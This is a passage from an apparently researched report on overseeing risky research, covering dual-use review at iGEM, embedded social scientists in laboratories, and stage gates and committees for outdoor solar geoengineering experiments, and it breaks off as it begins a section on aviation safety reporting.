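The worst outcomes are also so rare that a rule can appear to work for decades without preventing anything. Experimenters have to measure something more frequent, such as declarations or near misses, but these measures can be misleading. A fall in reported near misses may mean that laboratories have become safer or that people have stopped reporting.

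### Eighteen reviewers and four old projects

Agreement among expert reviewers is one part of oversight that is easier to test. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) tested it using past iGEM entries in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*. In 2021 they recruited 18 experts and 49 students, gave them summaries of four projects that had raised concern, and asked them to rate the risk of misuse from 1 to 5. Between 8 and 11 experts assessed each project.

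The experts disagreed with one another about as much as the students did, and their ratings for two of the projects covered four of the five possible scores. One team had planned to use insects to spread viruses that protect crops from bacteria. Two of the eight experts who reviewed it would have stopped the project. If a quarter of all experts share that view, the chance that a randomly chosen panel of five includes none of them is 0.75⁵, or about 24%, so the decision could depend on who sits on the panel.

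Another project, from 2018, was meant to make a fungus better at killing cockroaches by helping it evade their immune systems. iGEM considers the project a near miss because someone could apply the same methods to other pathogens, and in 2019 iGEM introduced new policies on gain-of-function work. Yet this project received the lowest average risk rating of the four, and none of the experts would have stopped it. iGEM may have been too cautious, or the experts may have overlooked a danger. The study cannot show which, because nobody knows the correct ratings.

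The students rated each project twice, before and after answering questions adapted from the government's guide to dual-use review. On average, their ratings did not change. This suggests that a longer form may not make researchers more alert, although the questions may still help a reviewer choose precautions.

The results probably exaggerate the disagreement in real reviews. The experts worked alone, could not ask the teams questions, and saw only projects that were neither obviously safe nor obviously dangerous. Real panels discuss their cases, which may reduce disagreement but can also strengthen a mistaken consensus.

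### The FBI and community laboratories

The FBI's Biological Countermeasures Unit took a more personal approach, and around 2010 it began to build relationships with universities, companies and community laboratories, where amateurs do biology with shared equipment. Edward You, the agent in charge, argued that biology differs from nuclear technology because pathogens already exist in nature and people could create them without a large facility or a government's support. He therefore thought oversight should be as dispersed as the science, with researchers and amateurs themselves looking out for suspicious activity. In his talks, he made fun of the FBI's image, assuring audiences that it was there to help.

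An amateur who has met a friendly FBI agent is more likely to call one about a strange request. But the FBI never explained how it would judge whether the outreach was working. Evans and his co-authors suggest that it could have collected structured feedback from the laboratories and had its field offices compare how they built relationships. Without such measures, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the laboratories trusted the FBI or were just being polite to a police agency, or whether the programme depended on one persuasive agent.

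### What organisations told the casebook team

Evans and the Stanford researcher Megan Palmer also led a project to collect the risk management experience that institutions rarely share. Greene, Brink and colleagues (2023), in *The Biorisk Management Casebook*, started with a list of 380 organisations and found some evidence of risk management at 52 of them. They approached 33, heard back from 22, and published detailed case studies of eight, including iGEM, the journal *Science* and the Dutch government's biosecurity office. They also interviewed people at 12 more. The project drew on consultations and interviews with more than 70 experts and practitioners over two years, according to Stanford CISAC.

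It was often unclear who was responsible for what. Advisory bodies have called on funders, publishers and suppliers to manage risks, but in practice research institutions seem to manage much of the risk, and some of the other groups explicitly rely on them to do so. iGEM had relied on the University of Minnesota in the same way.

Many organisations adapted official lists of dangerous agents or experiments. A few went further, such as the Dutch office, whose questionnaire, the Dual-Use Quickscan, also covers ecological, economic and social harm. The team had planned to study protection against deliberate misuse, but found so few formal procedures for it that they widened the project to include accidents.

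Even organisations with well-established practices rarely wrote them down, and many were reluctant to share them. Greene and colleagues attribute some of this to "organizational imposter syndrome", an organisation's fear that others will find its procedures substandard. Some organisations that may have held back for this reason had procedures at least as good as their peers'.

The casebook cannot establish which procedures work, because its evidence consists of experts' opinions and organisations' reports about themselves. One interviewee described a dramatic fall in laboratory accidents after a change of procedures, but a single recollection is weak evidence. American organisations are overrepresented, and industry is not included. The organisations sampled all had procedures and were willing to discuss them, so documentation is probably worse elsewhere.

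### Leverage over students, laboratories and companies

iGEM has unusual power over its participants. They join voluntarily, want medals and need its permission to compete. Everyone starts a new project at about the same time, so the organisers can change a rule between seasons without disrupting work already under way. The teams also publish their laboratory notes on public websites, which gives reviewers another chance to notice something that a form left out.

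A research funder has comparable power, since a laboratory that loses its grant may have to close. But grants often last several years, and a scientist who has hired staff for an approved project will resist new conditions partway through. A funder could revise its rules annually for new grants and renewals, as Stanford could with its ethics review. The funder would learn more slowly than iGEM because it would wait longer to see how each group of projects turned out.

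The stakes are also lower at iGEM, which excludes the most dangerous pathogens and forbids any release, so a badly written rule is unlikely to cause a disaster. A high-containment laboratory has less room for trial and error, but it could still experiment with reporting, training or who sits on its review panel while keeping its physical safeguards unchanged.

Expert advice would be difficult to extend to thousands of laboratories. iGEM could consult George Church and Kevin Esvelt, who had built gene drives, but few people have that experience. Millett and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of review may not scale, and that relying on a handful of experts is risky if one of them is wrong. They also point out that a competition can write a policy much faster than a country can.

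iGEM's methods would be hardest to apply to a company that pays for its own research. It has no medal to lose and good commercial reasons to keep its laboratory notes private. A supplier, insurer or major customer could make safety review a condition of doing business, but the company might find another that did not. A legal duty would be harder to avoid, although legislators would then have to write regular revision into the law.

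iGEM may also influence laboratories through the people it trains. It has more than 75,000 alumni, and some of them will go on to run laboratories and companies. There is little evidence yet on how they behave once nobody is awarding medals, and the competition does not reliably teach even the basic ideas. When the Bielefeld students surveyed 249 people, mostly students, from 63 iGEM teams in 2018, 61% did not know the definition of "dual use", and 60% did not know whom to contact with a concern.

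## Social scientists working inside laboratories

iGEM's reviewers read about each project twice a season, and a university's biosafety officer inspects laboratories from time to time. Neither is usually in the room when a student decides which gene to insert or where to throw away leftover material. Some laboratories have let a social scientist or ethicist work among the researchers for several months and discuss such decisions while there is still time to change them.

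Supporters call this "midstream modulation". Flipse and colleagues define the midstream as the research and development between funding and the use of the results, and modulation as steering this work without changing it radically. Stanford's ethics review comes before the midstream, and the NeurIPS checklist at the end of it. In *What happens in the Lab*, Schuurbiers (2011) notes that American and European policies had called for scientists to consider social and ethical issues during research, an aim often called responsible innovation, but had left open how to do so.

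### Four prompts

Erik Fisher of Arizona State University developed the main method, Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), during a 33-month pilot study in a nanotechnology laboratory. He did not try to change anyone's decisions, but one researcher changed several as a result of the study, according to the summary in *nanotechnology and society*.

Later versions are much shorter. The embedded person interviews a researcher at the start, meets him regularly for 12 weeks, usually once a week, and repeats the first interview at the end. In between, she watches experiments and attends lab meetings. At each session the two of them take one decision and work through four prompts. Schuurbiers, who was the embedded ethicist in two laboratories, describes a doctoral student's decision at Delft University of Technology that fits the prompts well:

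| Prompt | What it covers | The Delft student's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | A decision the researcher has to make soon | Which gene to put into a micro-organism |
| Considerations | What matters in making it | How well the gene would work, whether a plasmid was available, scientific novelty, and unease about human DNA |
| Alternatives | Different ways to proceed | A human gene, a mouse gene, or DNA synthesised from the human sequence |
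| Outcomes | The likely choice and its consequences | The mouse gene, which he thought was "safer" |

The student had discussed the technical points with his supervisors, but not whether it was acceptable to put "a piece of human in a micro-organism". The session uncovered a moral reason behind a choice that looked purely technical, but it did not change the decision, because he had already chosen the mouse gene.

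Practitioners differ on how hard to challenge researchers. Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn (2026), in *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, say the questions should draw out the researcher's own values without adding any. Schuurbiers was more combative and asked the student why the source of a gene should matter if a gene is only a sequence of base pairs. His approach is more likely to raise something the researcher has overlooked, but makes it harder to tell whether a changed answer reflects a new opinion or politeness.

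### Nanomaterials in the municipal waste

The clearest change in a safety decision happened in an environmental engineering laboratory that worked with nanomaterials, which are engineered at a scale of billionths of a metre. Bastien Miorin, a political science student, asked a researcher there how the group disposed of them. The researcher called the conversation "a waste of time" and dismissed the idea that the public might be concerned. According to *STIR*, Fisher and Guston's (2012) report to NSF, he soon afterwards stopped throwing nanomaterials into the municipal waste and called a lab meeting to decide whether they were hazardous.

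The group could not settle the question. The laboratory needed a safety officer or regulator who could set a rule, and STIR does not provide one. The researcher still came to think that such conversations were worthwhile, because they can reveal policy problems that nobody would notice without knowing the daily work.

In one of his laboratories, Schuurbiers saw researchers put on two plastic gloves to protect their skin from a harmful chemical, then open a cupboard without first taking one off. When he mentioned this at his last lab meeting, the group argued heatedly about safety rules, especially the one on lab coats, which hardly anyone followed. A few days later, several members were wearing coats. One explained that he had already been meaning to wear his but expected to "raise some eyebrows", and that he put it on after the talk, when he saw a colleague wearing one.

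A year and a half after Schuurbiers's second study, the laboratory's director told him that some new practices had lasted and others had not. The director thought they lasted only if they related to the student's own research motivations. If that is generally true, it seriously limits the method, which is supposed to make researchers consider the interests of people outside the laboratory.

Other changes had less to do with risk. A genetics laboratory started a newsletter for patients. A researcher studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates shifted his attention from the wet cycle to the dry cycle, an option that had come up in an earlier session.

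### Twenty laboratories without controls

Fisher's project placed ten doctoral students in two laboratories each, for a total of twenty laboratories in ten countries on three continents. Each student's two laboratories worked in similar fields but were usually in different countries, so the student could compare how laboratories responded in different places. Neither laboratory could serve as a control, because both had an embedded student.

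Schuurbiers's two studies, at Delft and Arizona State, came closer to a controlled comparison. He worked with four doctoral students for 12 weeks, spending 8 to 12 hours a week in the laboratory, and interviewed four others only at the beginning and end. However, the controls belonged to the same research groups as the participants, so they could easily have picked up the same ideas, and eight people are too few for a reliable comparison. Schuurbiers also concedes that it is hard to identify what caused a student to learn something. For example, one student found a calculation error while preparing for both their sessions with him and a work meeting.

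Most of the evidence comes from the embedded researchers, who asked the questions, recorded the answers and judged whether the answers had changed. In the NSF report, Fisher was also describing his own method to the agency that had funded the project. When a scientist at first denies making any decisions and later acknowledges making them, Fisher and Guston regard the change as a typical sign of learning. It may be, but almost anyone would start to talk about decisions after being asked about them for weeks.

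Some supporting evidence comes from the laboratories. Nine of their scientists and engineers, including five directors of laboratories or institutes, agreed to present the work in Washington with the social scientists who had studied them. They evidently valued the experience, but laboratories that disliked the idea of hosting social scientists had probably not invited any.

The evaluation by Yaddanapudi and colleagues, published in May 2026, has many of the same weaknesses. It had no control group and only five participants, all early-career researchers from a large German COVID-19 project, one of whom dropped out after five weeks for lack of time. After a first visit in person, three of the five held their sessions online, so the social researcher was only partly embedded.

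Two of the remaining four made practical changes. One looked for ways to make a product more affordable, and the other redistributed project money within the research group. In the most detailed example, a participant at first thought that presenting results to the public would take time away from the laboratory, but by the twelfth week was planning to take part in the institute's open day. The participant had also received "very nice reflections from the public", which could explain the new enthusiasm just as well as the sessions could. Yaddanapudi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot neatly separate the effect of the sessions from ordinary professional development, and that an interviewer may steer the conversation towards topics where she expects reflection.

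A university could run a better test by offering the sessions to 30 laboratories and picking 15 at random to have them first. Safety officers who did not know which 15 had gone first could then check waste disposal and protective clothing in all 30.

### The breakdown at SynBERC

The Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC), a group of American laboratories led from the University of California, Berkeley, gave social scientists a permanent place in its research programme. NSF granted the centre about $23.3 million and required it to study the ethical, security and social aspects of its work, which the centre did under the name Human Practices. According to the Wilson Center's *Synbio in Society*, it was the first initiative to explicitly integrate social scientists into synthetic biology.

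The Berkeley anthropologist Paul Rabinow had large ambitions for the experiment. In *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice*, he and Bennett argued that ethicists, anthropologists and biologists were working on shared problems, and that collaboration required more than observation, advice or "submission to oversight". In a review of their later book about it, the British social scientists Balmer and Bulpin describe the experiment's goal as a major change in how scientists see themselves and their work, guided by values such as dignity, friendship and justice.

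The centre's managers wanted something more practical. Kevin Costa, the administrative director, complained that Rabinow never produced a handbook that scientists and companies could understand. The companies had also asked for advice on talking to the public after a disaster, according to a New York Times article by Jennifer Gollan, reproduced in GMWatch's *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011). Rabinow replied that a communication plan was not his responsibility. He said he had proposed practical security measures in memos and in conversations with the centre's director, Jay Keasling, who had largely ignored them.

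The division of labour may have added to the confusion. According to *Human Practice*, SynBERC's description of the programme, Kenneth Oye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was in charge of applied research on security, environmental and health risks, and Rabinow was in charge of fundamental research on "Ethics and Ontology". Yet Gollan calls Rabinow a biosafety expert whom the centre hired to evaluate security as well as ethics.

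Rabinow reported to the centre's top administrators but could not make them act. NSF had more power, and in March 2010 it criticised parts of the security research as "primarily observational" and called for a change of leadership. Six months later Drew Endy, a bioengineer and already SynBERC's strategic director, replaced Rabinow, which put an insider with a stake in the centre's success in charge of questioning its work. Rabinow stayed on as a researcher until he resigned in July 2011, and three of his doctoral students also left.

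Rabinow called the centre's scientists "profoundly irresponsible", while Keasling said Rabinow had failed to do his job. Costa thought the scientists had been waiting for Rabinow to lead, and Rabinow had been waiting for them to show more enthusiasm. Costa's account is probably closest to the truth, although Costa worked for the centre.

They also disagreed about the danger. Rabinow feared that someone could order harmless-looking pieces of DNA and assemble them into a deadly virus. Keasling considered it "kind of far-fetched" that a terrorist would use a company this way. Federal officials evidently took the possibility more seriously, since they were already advising suppliers to screen orders.

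Balmer and Bulpin report that the quarrel complicated collaborations elsewhere, because natural scientists and engineers sometimes used Rabinow's name as shorthand for their anxieties about social scientists in synthetic biology. Bundschuh, in a German review of the book, notes that the social scientists had to understand the biologists' work but not the other way round. Rabinow and Bennett concluded that collaboration where power is so unequal will almost certainly fail without fundamental changes.

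### Access without authority

Anthony Stavrianakis, one of the students who left SynBERC, was also among Fisher's ten. In his STIR studies he met a scientist who was at first wary of any talk of ethics but later said that ethics and science could "work well together". He asked her only to talk with him, whereas at SynBERC Rabinow and his students wanted the centre to change its security. The contrast supports the main objection to embedding, that visitors without authority are welcome only as long as they ask for little, and so become either decoration or helpers.

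Laboratories tend to give visiting social scientists a familiar role. Some scientists expect an ethics enforcer. Schuurbiers sometimes served as an efficiency adviser, suggesting that one student mix a chemical solution in larger batches and that another look for a signalling compound by a different route. SynBERC's industrial partners wanted help with public relations. Balmer and Bulpin describe another role, studying "ethical, legal and social implications", in which the social scientist examines the consequences of research without trying to change the research. SynBERC's scientists kept returning to this model even though Rabinow and Bennett openly rejected it. Laboratories are comfortable with all these roles except the enforcer's, because the others don't involve asking whether an experiment should go ahead.

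Higher status can help social scientists influence a project. Balmer and Bulpin, in *Left to their own devices*, describe their work with an iGEM team whose grant had a social scientist as co-investigator and paid for Balmer's post. The team treated Balmer as the equal of its science and engineering advisers, which made the students more willing to spend time on social questions. However, undergraduates are easier to persuade than the head of a research centre.

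Supporters of embedding reply, with fairly good evidence, that trust gives the visitor access no inspector has. An inspector might have found nanomaterials in the municipal waste, but the Delft student would probably not have told an inspector about his unease over human DNA. After Schuurbiers's American study, three of the four participants contacted him several times with further observations and requests. Shannon Conley, another of Fisher's students, gained the trust of a genetics laboratory partly by becoming good at its experiments.

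But access helps oversight only if someone acts on the problems the visitor finds. Researchers may talk freely because the visitor cannot punish them, so a general duty to report every breach would probably end such conversations. The laboratory and the visitor might preserve most of the trust by agreeing before the visit on a few serious dangers that she would have to report to the safety officer or funder. She would keep everything else confidential. Outside evaluators working in AI companies need a similar agreement. It would also help if someone other than the laboratory paid the visitor. Fisher's project had its own NSF grant, whereas Rabinow worked for the centre he was supposed to evaluate.

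Even then, an embedded visitor is unlikely to change what a whole field works on. Wynne, commenting on Schuurbiers's study, recalls that plant science changed direction mainly because of public controversy between about 1996 and 2004, when protesters destroyed field trials, and that social scientists played only a minor part. Schuurbiers's most searching conversations were about the purpose of research. His participants said that nobody can predict which research will benefit society, so science should be free of demands for relevance. Yet private investors who wanted practical results were paying for most of their projects. The participants came to see the contradiction, but Schuurbiers does not claim that they changed their work because of it.

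The method also takes a lot of time. At Schuurbiers's rate of 8 to 12 hours a week, one person could work in about three laboratories at once, or 12 a year. A university with 120 laboratories would need ten people to visit each one once a year, which is more than many institutions employ for biosafety and biosecurity. A university would therefore have to choose which laboratories to include, and it could start with those like the nanomaterials laboratory, where the researchers do not know which safety rules apply.

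## Stage gates for outdoor climate experiments

A stage gate is a point in a project at which work stops until the team has met stated conditions and someone has decided that it may continue. It is meant to give outsiders the power to delay an experiment, whereas a social scientist who visits a laboratory can only ask about it.

Several projects in solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, have tried stage gates or something close to them. The idea for solar geoengineering came from volcanoes. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the Earth by about 0.5°C for two years (Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo, 2013, *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research*). Doing this deliberately might protect people from dangerous warming. It could also disrupt rainfall, distract governments from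 cutting emissions, and cause very fast warming if it suddenly stopped (UC Santa Cruz, 2024). In *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026), the climate scientist Jessica Wan says the subject was "pretty taboo for a long time".

Small outdoor tests mostly fall outside biosafety and human-subjects review because they involve no pathogens or volunteers, so the projects or their funders had to create their own oversight.

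| Project | Planned release | Who could stop it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE, Britain, 2011–12 | About 150 litres of water | The funders and the team | The team cancelled the test |
| SCoPEx test flight, Sweden, 2021 | Nothing | Harvard, the team and the launch company | The launch company cancelled the flight, and the lead scientist later ended the project |
| Alameda, California, 2024 | Sea-salt spray | The university, the host museum and the city | The city stopped the test |
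| ARIA programme, Britain, since 2025 | Seawater on Arctic ice, in the earliest case | ARIA, the funder, and any authority whose permit a team needs | The oversight committee backed the sea-ice tests |

### The SPICE balloon

Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) was a British university project on spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. For its one outdoor experiment, the team planned to tether a balloon a kilometre up and pump water to it through a hose. The water would come out as a mist and evaporate before reaching the ground. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder, gave the project £1.6 million, according to Cressey's *Canceled*.

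EPSRC chose SPICE at a "sandpit", an intensive workshop in March 2010 where researchers devised projects and competed for money on the spot. Only two social scientists took part. According to *The EPSRC's Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective*, which draws on interviews with people involved, one participant recalled that people discussed ethics at the start, then lost sight of it until "the final hurdle", when the organisers saw what they had chosen to fund. EPSRC then made the balloon test conditional on a stage gate.

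Richard Owen, an environmental scientist who works on research policy, wrote five criteria for the gate. The sociologist Phil Macnaghten chaired the panel that questioned the team on 15 June 2011. The other members were a second sociologist, an atmospheric scientist, an aerospace engineer and an environmental campaigner.

| Criterion | Panel's finding |
|---|---|
| The team has identified the risks of the test and can manage them | Met |
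| The test complies with the relevant regulations | Met |
| The team has explained the nature and purpose of the project clearly | More work needed |
| The team has described future uses and their effects, and has a way to review them | More work needed |
| The team has a way to find out what the public and interested groups think | More work needed |

A stage gate has to make clear whether work may go on, but the panel recorded the result as "pass pending", which did not. A panel member later recalled that they had all agreed that failing one criterion would mean failing the whole review, which put pressure on them to avoid the word "fail". Matthew Watson, the Earth scientist who led SPICE, wrote the next day that the team had passed, pending some further effort. In September the universities and one of the funders announced that the test would probably take place within months, and cited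 the review as evidence that they were acting responsibly. In November Macnaghten and Owen wrote in *Nature* that the project was still under review.

Meanwhile an international coalition of campaign groups had written to the British energy secretary to object. The funders postponed the test so that the team could consult more people, and the panel never met again.

About a year into the project, the team also learned of a patent application for a way of carrying particles into the stratosphere by balloon or airship. The applicants included Hugh Hunt, the Cambridge engineer in charge of the balloon, and Peter Davidson, a consultant who had been a mentor at the sandpit, where mentors helped recommend which projects to fund. Davidson said he had told EPSRC that he might have intellectual property, and that he had stayed out of the discussions of SPICE. Hunt said that engineers routinely protect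 their inventions and that any income would go to climate charities. Cressey reported no suggestion that anyone had acted improperly, but Watson called the application "a potentially significant conflict of interest". None of the five criteria dealt with financial interests.

In May 2012 Watson announced that the team had called off the test. He cited the patent and the lack of agreed rules for such experiments, although he found it hard to imagine "a more environmentally benign experiment". The modelling and laboratory work continued. EPSRC could have refused the test at the stage gate but never had to.

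### A framework drawn from SPICE

Jack Stilgoe, a social scientist at University College London, worked with Owen and Macnaghten to turn this experience into a general four-part framework for responsible innovation, which they published in 2013.

Anticipation means working out what a technology might lead to, including uses that nobody intends. For SPICE, one such outcome would be that governments spray particles for decades and then cannot safely stop. Reflection (the three authors call it "reflexivity") means researchers examining their own assumptions and interests, such as a patent. Inclusion means involving people from outside the field. Responsiveness means being able and willing to change the project based on what researchers learn from the other three.

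Responsiveness is the most demanding part, because a team can hold public meetings and then proceed as planned anyway. It is also the easiest part to lose when the framework is turned into policy. EPSRC adopted a version of the framework in October 2013 as "anticipate, reflect, engage and act". Owen thought the meaning was unchanged, but few of the scientists who had to apply the policy had helped to develop it or knew anything about it.

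The framework is more useful for planning a project than for deciding whether to stop one. It doesn't specify how much anticipation or inclusion is enough, so a funder that wants a gate still has to write criteria and name someone to apply them. It also relies heavily on one unfinished experiment, for which Owen wrote the criteria and Macnaghten chaired the panel.

### Harvard's committee and the Swedish flight

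The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was a plan to release particles from a high-altitude balloon and measure how they behaved. The Harvard scientists behind it, Frank Keutsch and David Keith, also wanted to set an example of good governance.

In 2019 Harvard set up an advisory committee for SCoPEx, and Keutsch Group's *SCoPEx Governance* describes the steps Harvard took to keep the committee independent. Three outside experts formed a search committee, which recommended a chair with no significant ties to the team and then helped the chair find members. Two senior Harvard officials made the appointments. The members, who included lawyers, climate researchers and risk analysts, were unpaid.

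The committee was not fully separate from the experiment. Keutsch had a say in its terms of reference. Harvard's Solar Geoengineering Research Program was to provide up to $335,000 for the committee's workshops and reports. According to The Harvard Crimson, the program also channelled money from Bill Gates to the experiment. The committee could only advise, although Harvard promised to respond to its initial report before starting any field experiment.

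The team planned a first flight for June 2021 from Esrange, a launch site near Kiruna in northern Sweden. The balloon would test steering, power and communications and release nothing. The state-owned Swedish Space Corporation (SSC), which runs the site, said in its *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021) that it would not fly without a favourable recommendation from the committee, and would then make the final decision itself. This gave the committee's advice more force than Harvard's own rules did.

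The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, joined Swedish environmental groups in demanding that the flight be cancelled. In its *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, the council objected that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society at large, and that the technology could have catastrophic consequences. The committee then recommended public engagement in Sweden before any SCoPEx research there, as *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021) reports. SSC dropped the flight at the end of March, with Harvard's agreement.

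The engagement never happened. In Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024), a former chair of the committee describes a struggle over whether the committee or the scientists should lead it. She thinks the underlying mistake was that Harvard created the committee several years after work on SCoPEx had begun, so its members could not influence the early choices, and outsiders suspected that its purpose was to justify the project. Shuchi Talati, who co-chaired the committee in its last two years, adds in *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance* (2024) that Harvard had intended the committee for an experiment in the United States.

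By August 2023 the team had suspended work. According to Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*, Keutsch announced on 18 March 2024 that he was no longer pursuing the experiment, the same day the committee published its final report. The committee had no veto power. Sikina Jinnah, its other co-chair, said she and some colleagues would have wanted more work on public engagement before recommending that the project proceed.

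Talati disagrees with people on both sides who cite SCoPEx as proof that such oversight cannot work. The committee left a usable model for reviewing a project's finances, safety, legality, scientific merit and public engagement. But no experiment completed the full review, so nobody knows whether it can produce a decision in a reasonable time.

### Salt spray on an aircraft carrier

In Alameda, a city on San Francisco Bay, local authorities became involved after the experiment had started. Researchers from the University of Washington and SilverLining, a non-profit funding the work, had arranged in 2023 to use the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum (The Maritime Executive's *City of Alameda Halts Climate Tech Experiment Aboard a WWII Carrier* (2024)). On 2 April 2024 they began spraying tiny sea-salt particles across the flight deck to test a machine whose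 successors might one day brighten clouds over the ocean.

The city council did not know about the Coastal Atmospheric Aerosol Research and Engagement project's test when it began. The city halted the test after news reports, according to CBS News' *Alameda nixes climate geoengineering experiment*. On 4 May the city announced that it had told the researchers to stop, citing possible health concerns (University of Washington's *Cloud brightening study in California is halted by local officials*). The city also considered the test a breach of the museum's lease.

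The city's experts then evaluated the spray and found that the tests posed little or no risk (Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment*). On 5 June all five council members voted to end the experiment anyway. The former SCoPEx chair considers the experiment well designed and responsible but respects the decision, and attributes it partly to the lack of a genuine process for involving the public.

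Residents had reason to want a say because they might breathe the spray. The researchers could have asked the city for the same safety evaluation before they started, when a favourable result would have been more likely to persuade people. The city could act quickly because it happened to be the museum's landlord, and it might have had much less power over a test on a ship at sea.

### ARIA's outdoor experiments

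The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has tried to avoid several of these mistakes. According to ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026), its Exploring Climate Cooling programme is worth £56.8 million and includes five projects with outdoor experiments. ARIA does not fund deployment. It set up an oversight committee in late 2024, before it announced the research teams in May 2025. Talati is a member of the committee.

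Before an experiment, a team must complete an environmental impact assessment and consult the public. It then submits its plans and full documentation of the consultation to the committee, and ARIA's chief executive makes the final decision (ARIA, 2026). The committee can advise against funding an experiment unless the team changes it. It has no veto, but ARIA's *Oversight and governance* gives it the right to comment publicly and independently on funding decisions, so the chief executive could not quietly ignore its advice. ARIA also has a policy of open intellectual property for climate intervention, which addresses the problem SPICE ran into.

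The sea-ice project was the first to pass the assessments. Its researchers pump seawater from beneath Arctic ice over its surface to test whether this thickens the ice and slows its melting. On 9 December 2025, ARIA's Oversight Committee (2025) recommended funding the experiment on two conditions. ARIA had to confirm that the team had followed all relevant laws and permits, including Indigenous rights under the United Nations declaration, and the team had to continue "meaningful, respectful engagement" with local communities. Harvard had made no comparable check before it chose Kiruna. ARIA replied nine days later about a series of tests planned for January to summer 2026.

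The other projects have moved more slowly. When ARIA answered a request for environmental information in early 2026, it had finalised assessments for only one experiment, the sea-ice tests. In April other teams were still developing plans that had to go through consultation, the committee and the chief executive. Some may have received approval since. In November ARIA reported on its governance research, including two studies in which politics and national sovereignty tended to drive negotiations over climate cooling and scientific experts were often overlooked.

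ARIA wants the research to succeed, but it also set up the review committee and makes the final decision. Better timing cannot remove this weakness. In *A note on the announcement of Exploring Climate Cooling R&D Creators* (2025), the committee congratulated the funded teams and argued that any decision to develop, use or ban these methods should rest on as much information as possible. This position is reasonable, but people who think research makes deployment more likely will not see it as neutral.

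### Harmless tests with a disputed purpose

Almost everyone involved agreed that the SPICE and SCoPEx flights were physically harmless. In July 2020, eight months before the Swedish flight was called off, Edward Parson, an environmental law professor at UCLA, and his colleagues told the SCoPEx committee in *Comment on the Proposed Governance Framework* that a single experiment with a vanishingly small environmental impact was the wrong place to settle whether humanity should develop solar geoengineering.

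Their argument is partly practical. If a critic fears that governments will use solar geoengineering as an excuse to keep burning coal, a balloon team cannot meet the objection by changing its balloon, flight path or safety plan, and it has no authority over energy policy. If every team running a small experiment must still answer such questions, only rich institutions will be able to afford experiments, and society will know less about the technology when it has to decide. Parson and his colleagues wanted a separate public body to consider the large questions, while each team consulted people about its own test. A member of the SPICE panel had felt a similar mismatch when he expected to review a geoengineering technology but found himself assessing whether a balloon would float.

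For the SPICE consultation, researchers interviewed 29 people from campaign groups, science and elsewhere. Most agreed that the balloon test posed no direct environmental risk, and most still found it troubling. "The purpose was the problem," one said. They feared that each successful test would make the next one easier to justify, until deployment seemed normal. Stilgoe and colleagues, two of whom worked on SPICE, conclude that no official threshold for "small" experiments will earn public trust, because people will disagree about where to set it and because size is not what concerns them. The interviewers looked for critical but constructive views, so the results do not represent public opinion.

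The critics are right that purpose matters, and the patent showed that they had some reason to suspect early commercial interests. Dual-use reviewers also ask researchers about later uses of their work, as does Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which takes a week or two. For SPICE and SCoPEx, more depended on the answers, and the answers took longer. SCoPEx had a committee for almost five years without a single flight.

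The slippery-slope argument is weaker as a reason to stop a particular test. It applies just as well to computer models, which also bring deployment closer, and a test may reveal a reason not to deploy. Early tests also take place while a technology is still easy to redirect, as Collingridge observed. Parson's division of labour is therefore the better one in principle, but he and his colleagues acknowledged that no existing body was equipped to take on the large questions. Until one is, telling the Saami Council to raise its objections elsewhere effectively means dismissing them. ARIA's programme comes closest to the division Parson wanted, because one committee covers many experiments and the agency funds separate studies of governance, but a national funder cannot settle who should be allowed to cool the planet.

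The strictness of these reviews has also discouraged openness, which should worry both sides. While SPICE was attracting protests, a project called E-PEACE carried out an outdoor cloud-formation experiment that was clearly relevant to geoengineering. It did not use the geoengineering label and avoided some of the attention. After the Swedish cancellation, one of SCoPEx's lead investigators said that if the team tried again, "we won't be open in the same way". Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* describes the same pattern more widely: visible experiments meet resistance while similar ones advance out of public view.

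If oversight begins only when scientists declare a controversial purpose, they have a reason not to declare it. Funders could weaken that incentive by requiring researchers to publish a short notice for every outdoor atmospheric experiment, whatever its stated purpose. The notice would say what they will release, where and why, and who owns any related patents. It would take little time for a harmless project, and city councils could learn about experiments from the notice rather than from a newspaper.

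## Confidential reporting of accidents and near misses

Outsiders can learn from a public notice what a team plans to do, but usually only the people who were there know what nearly went wrong, and they may have good reasons to keep quiet. American aviation has dealt with this problem for 50 years through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), to which pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report hazards and mistakes, including their own.

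### The mountain near Dulles

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport in Virginia in poor visibility. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. The aircraft hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators learned that six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that United warned its own pilots but had no way to pass the details to pilots at other airlines.

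The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975. It recognised that its role in fining pilots and suspending their licences would "discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. It therefore asked NASA, which does aeronautics research and cannot punish pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA began on 15 April 1976. The FAA still funds the system, so the system's independence depends on NASA receiving the reports.

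### From a pilot's form to a corrected chart

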